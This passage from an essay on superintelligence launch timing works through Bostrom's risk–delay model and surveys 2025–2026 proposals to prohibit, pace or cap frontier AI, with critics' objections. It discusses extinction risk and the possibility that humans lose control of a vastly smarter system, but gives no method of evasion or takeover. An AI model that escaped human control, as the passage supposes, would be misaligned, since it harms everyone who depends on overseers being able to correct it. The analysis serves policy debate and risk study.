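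He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

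This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers made the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the ordinary death rate stays constant until launch and the risk from AI declines gradually. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 dies in each year of waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while each year raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5% of its current value. The table shows the results for a system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

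| Cut in AI risk each year | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit. In this model, giving less weight to distant years makes the best wait longer. If life after a successful launch would also be much better than life now, the best launch date is earlier.

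Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before anyone can build the system and a pause between building and launching it. He assumes researchers would learn about safety fastest in the first weeks and months after they had the real system to study. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers keep testing the system and use the results to decide when to launch, so repeated failures lead to a longer wait.

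He also thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later one. They might reasonably disagree with a healthy 25-year-old about how long to wait.

### What the timing model leaves out

Accepting a 97% risk for the sake of a longer average life means that nearly everyone would expect to die immediately, in return for a small chance of a very long life. Bostrom accepts that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss for twice as many years, and he includes a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. His standard setting for this lowers the highest acceptable risk only to about 93% if nothing else changes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent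 in present circumstances.

A deeper objection is that the model leaves out most of the ways a world without superintelligence could grow wiser. In the model, researchers make the AI safer while people wait, but governments don't get better at inspecting laboratories, rivals don't learn to trust each other, and nobody gets a clearer idea of what sort of future to want. These changes could make a later launch safer and the world after it better. Bostrom could count some of them as safety progress, but in his later models that progress slows to almost nothing a few years after the system is built, whereas institutions might keep improving for decades.

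Medicine could also improve enough to justify waiting. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, and says it might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a significant gap because narrow tools might produce one.

The world could also become less wise. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret projects or less careful countries. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress dangerously sudden once the pause ended. Enforcement might require an oppressive state, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He adds that his results don't imply any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose the launch date.

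The people who do influence that date may accept more risk than is good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who care about their own survival would rationally accept even more. Better safety techniques might then do little good, because developers could use them as a reason to launch sooner.

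### Ten million years or sixteen months

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies by more than ten million years. He estimated that each second of delay wastes enough resources for at least 10^14 human lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total value, whereas extinction loses all of it. If people could use those resources for a billion years, 1% of the value would equal ten million years of use.

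A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of killing everyone saves an average of about 80 million people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about sixteen months. So if only present people count and a launch would stop most deaths, a one-point reduction justifies a delay of about sixteen months instead of ten million years.

The papers don't contradict each other, because *Astronomical Waste* counts everyone who might ever live and *Optimal Timing* deliberately doesn't. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) also noted that speed matters more if only existing people count. Many readers will want to give some weight to both existing and possible future people. Because the number of possible future people is enormous, giving them even a little weight can favour much more caution, though some philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person harms anybody.

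### Prohibit, slow down or press on

The most cautious proposals would stop development until certain conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists national security and possible extinction among the reasons for the ban, and adds that AI tools could help solve major problems without superintelligence. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement calls for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

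Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty without an end date, covering advanced AI, the computers it needs and research into better methods. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building one after a very long delay.

Many people inside the companies ask for less. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but it doesn't say when anyone should slow down. One signatory warned in a comment that this works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

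Amodei, who called in September for slower progress, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

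In his November essay, he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, and he wants the government to have the power to halt dangerous development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period and has delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January.

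On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They say people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They suggest setting the thresholds using "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, but they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

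Some critics think these promises are far too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to lead on safety while staying ahead, and that its best practices are still inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. CBS News reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* that nonprofit groups went to court in November to stop five companies from developing more advanced models.

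People oppose slowing down for several reasons. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears falling behind China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets rich companies write rules that keep out competitors. He has a commercial interest, but so do the companies asking for rules. Others want the medical benefits sooner, which isn't a trivial reason given Bostrom's death toll.

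Fear of China is a weaker objection to a treaty that includes China than to an American pause. But such a treaty would be hard to reach. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

### Needing it later and refusing it now

Someone can believe that humanity will eventually need superintelligence to survive and still oppose building it today. The earlier estimates were a 10% risk from AI and about a 7% risk per century from everything else. If a successful superintelligence would remove all other dangers, as assumed before, building it now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting 20 years would expose people to about 1.5% of other risk, but if it cut the AI risk to 2%, their chance of survival would be about 96.5%.

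If they spent those 20 years without making AI any safer, their chance would fall to about 88.6%. If cutting the risk to 2% took a century, their chance would be about 91%, hardly better than building at once. So even if a good future requires superintelligence, the right delay still depends on how much safer waiting makes the launch and how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

Waiting also requires rivals to hold back, so it raises the same doubts about cooperation as governing a superintelligence. A country that expects others to cheat may prefer a risky launch of its own to a worse one by a rival. But if it can verify that rivals have stopped, believing that superintelligence is necessary is a reason to hurry only if the need is also urgent.
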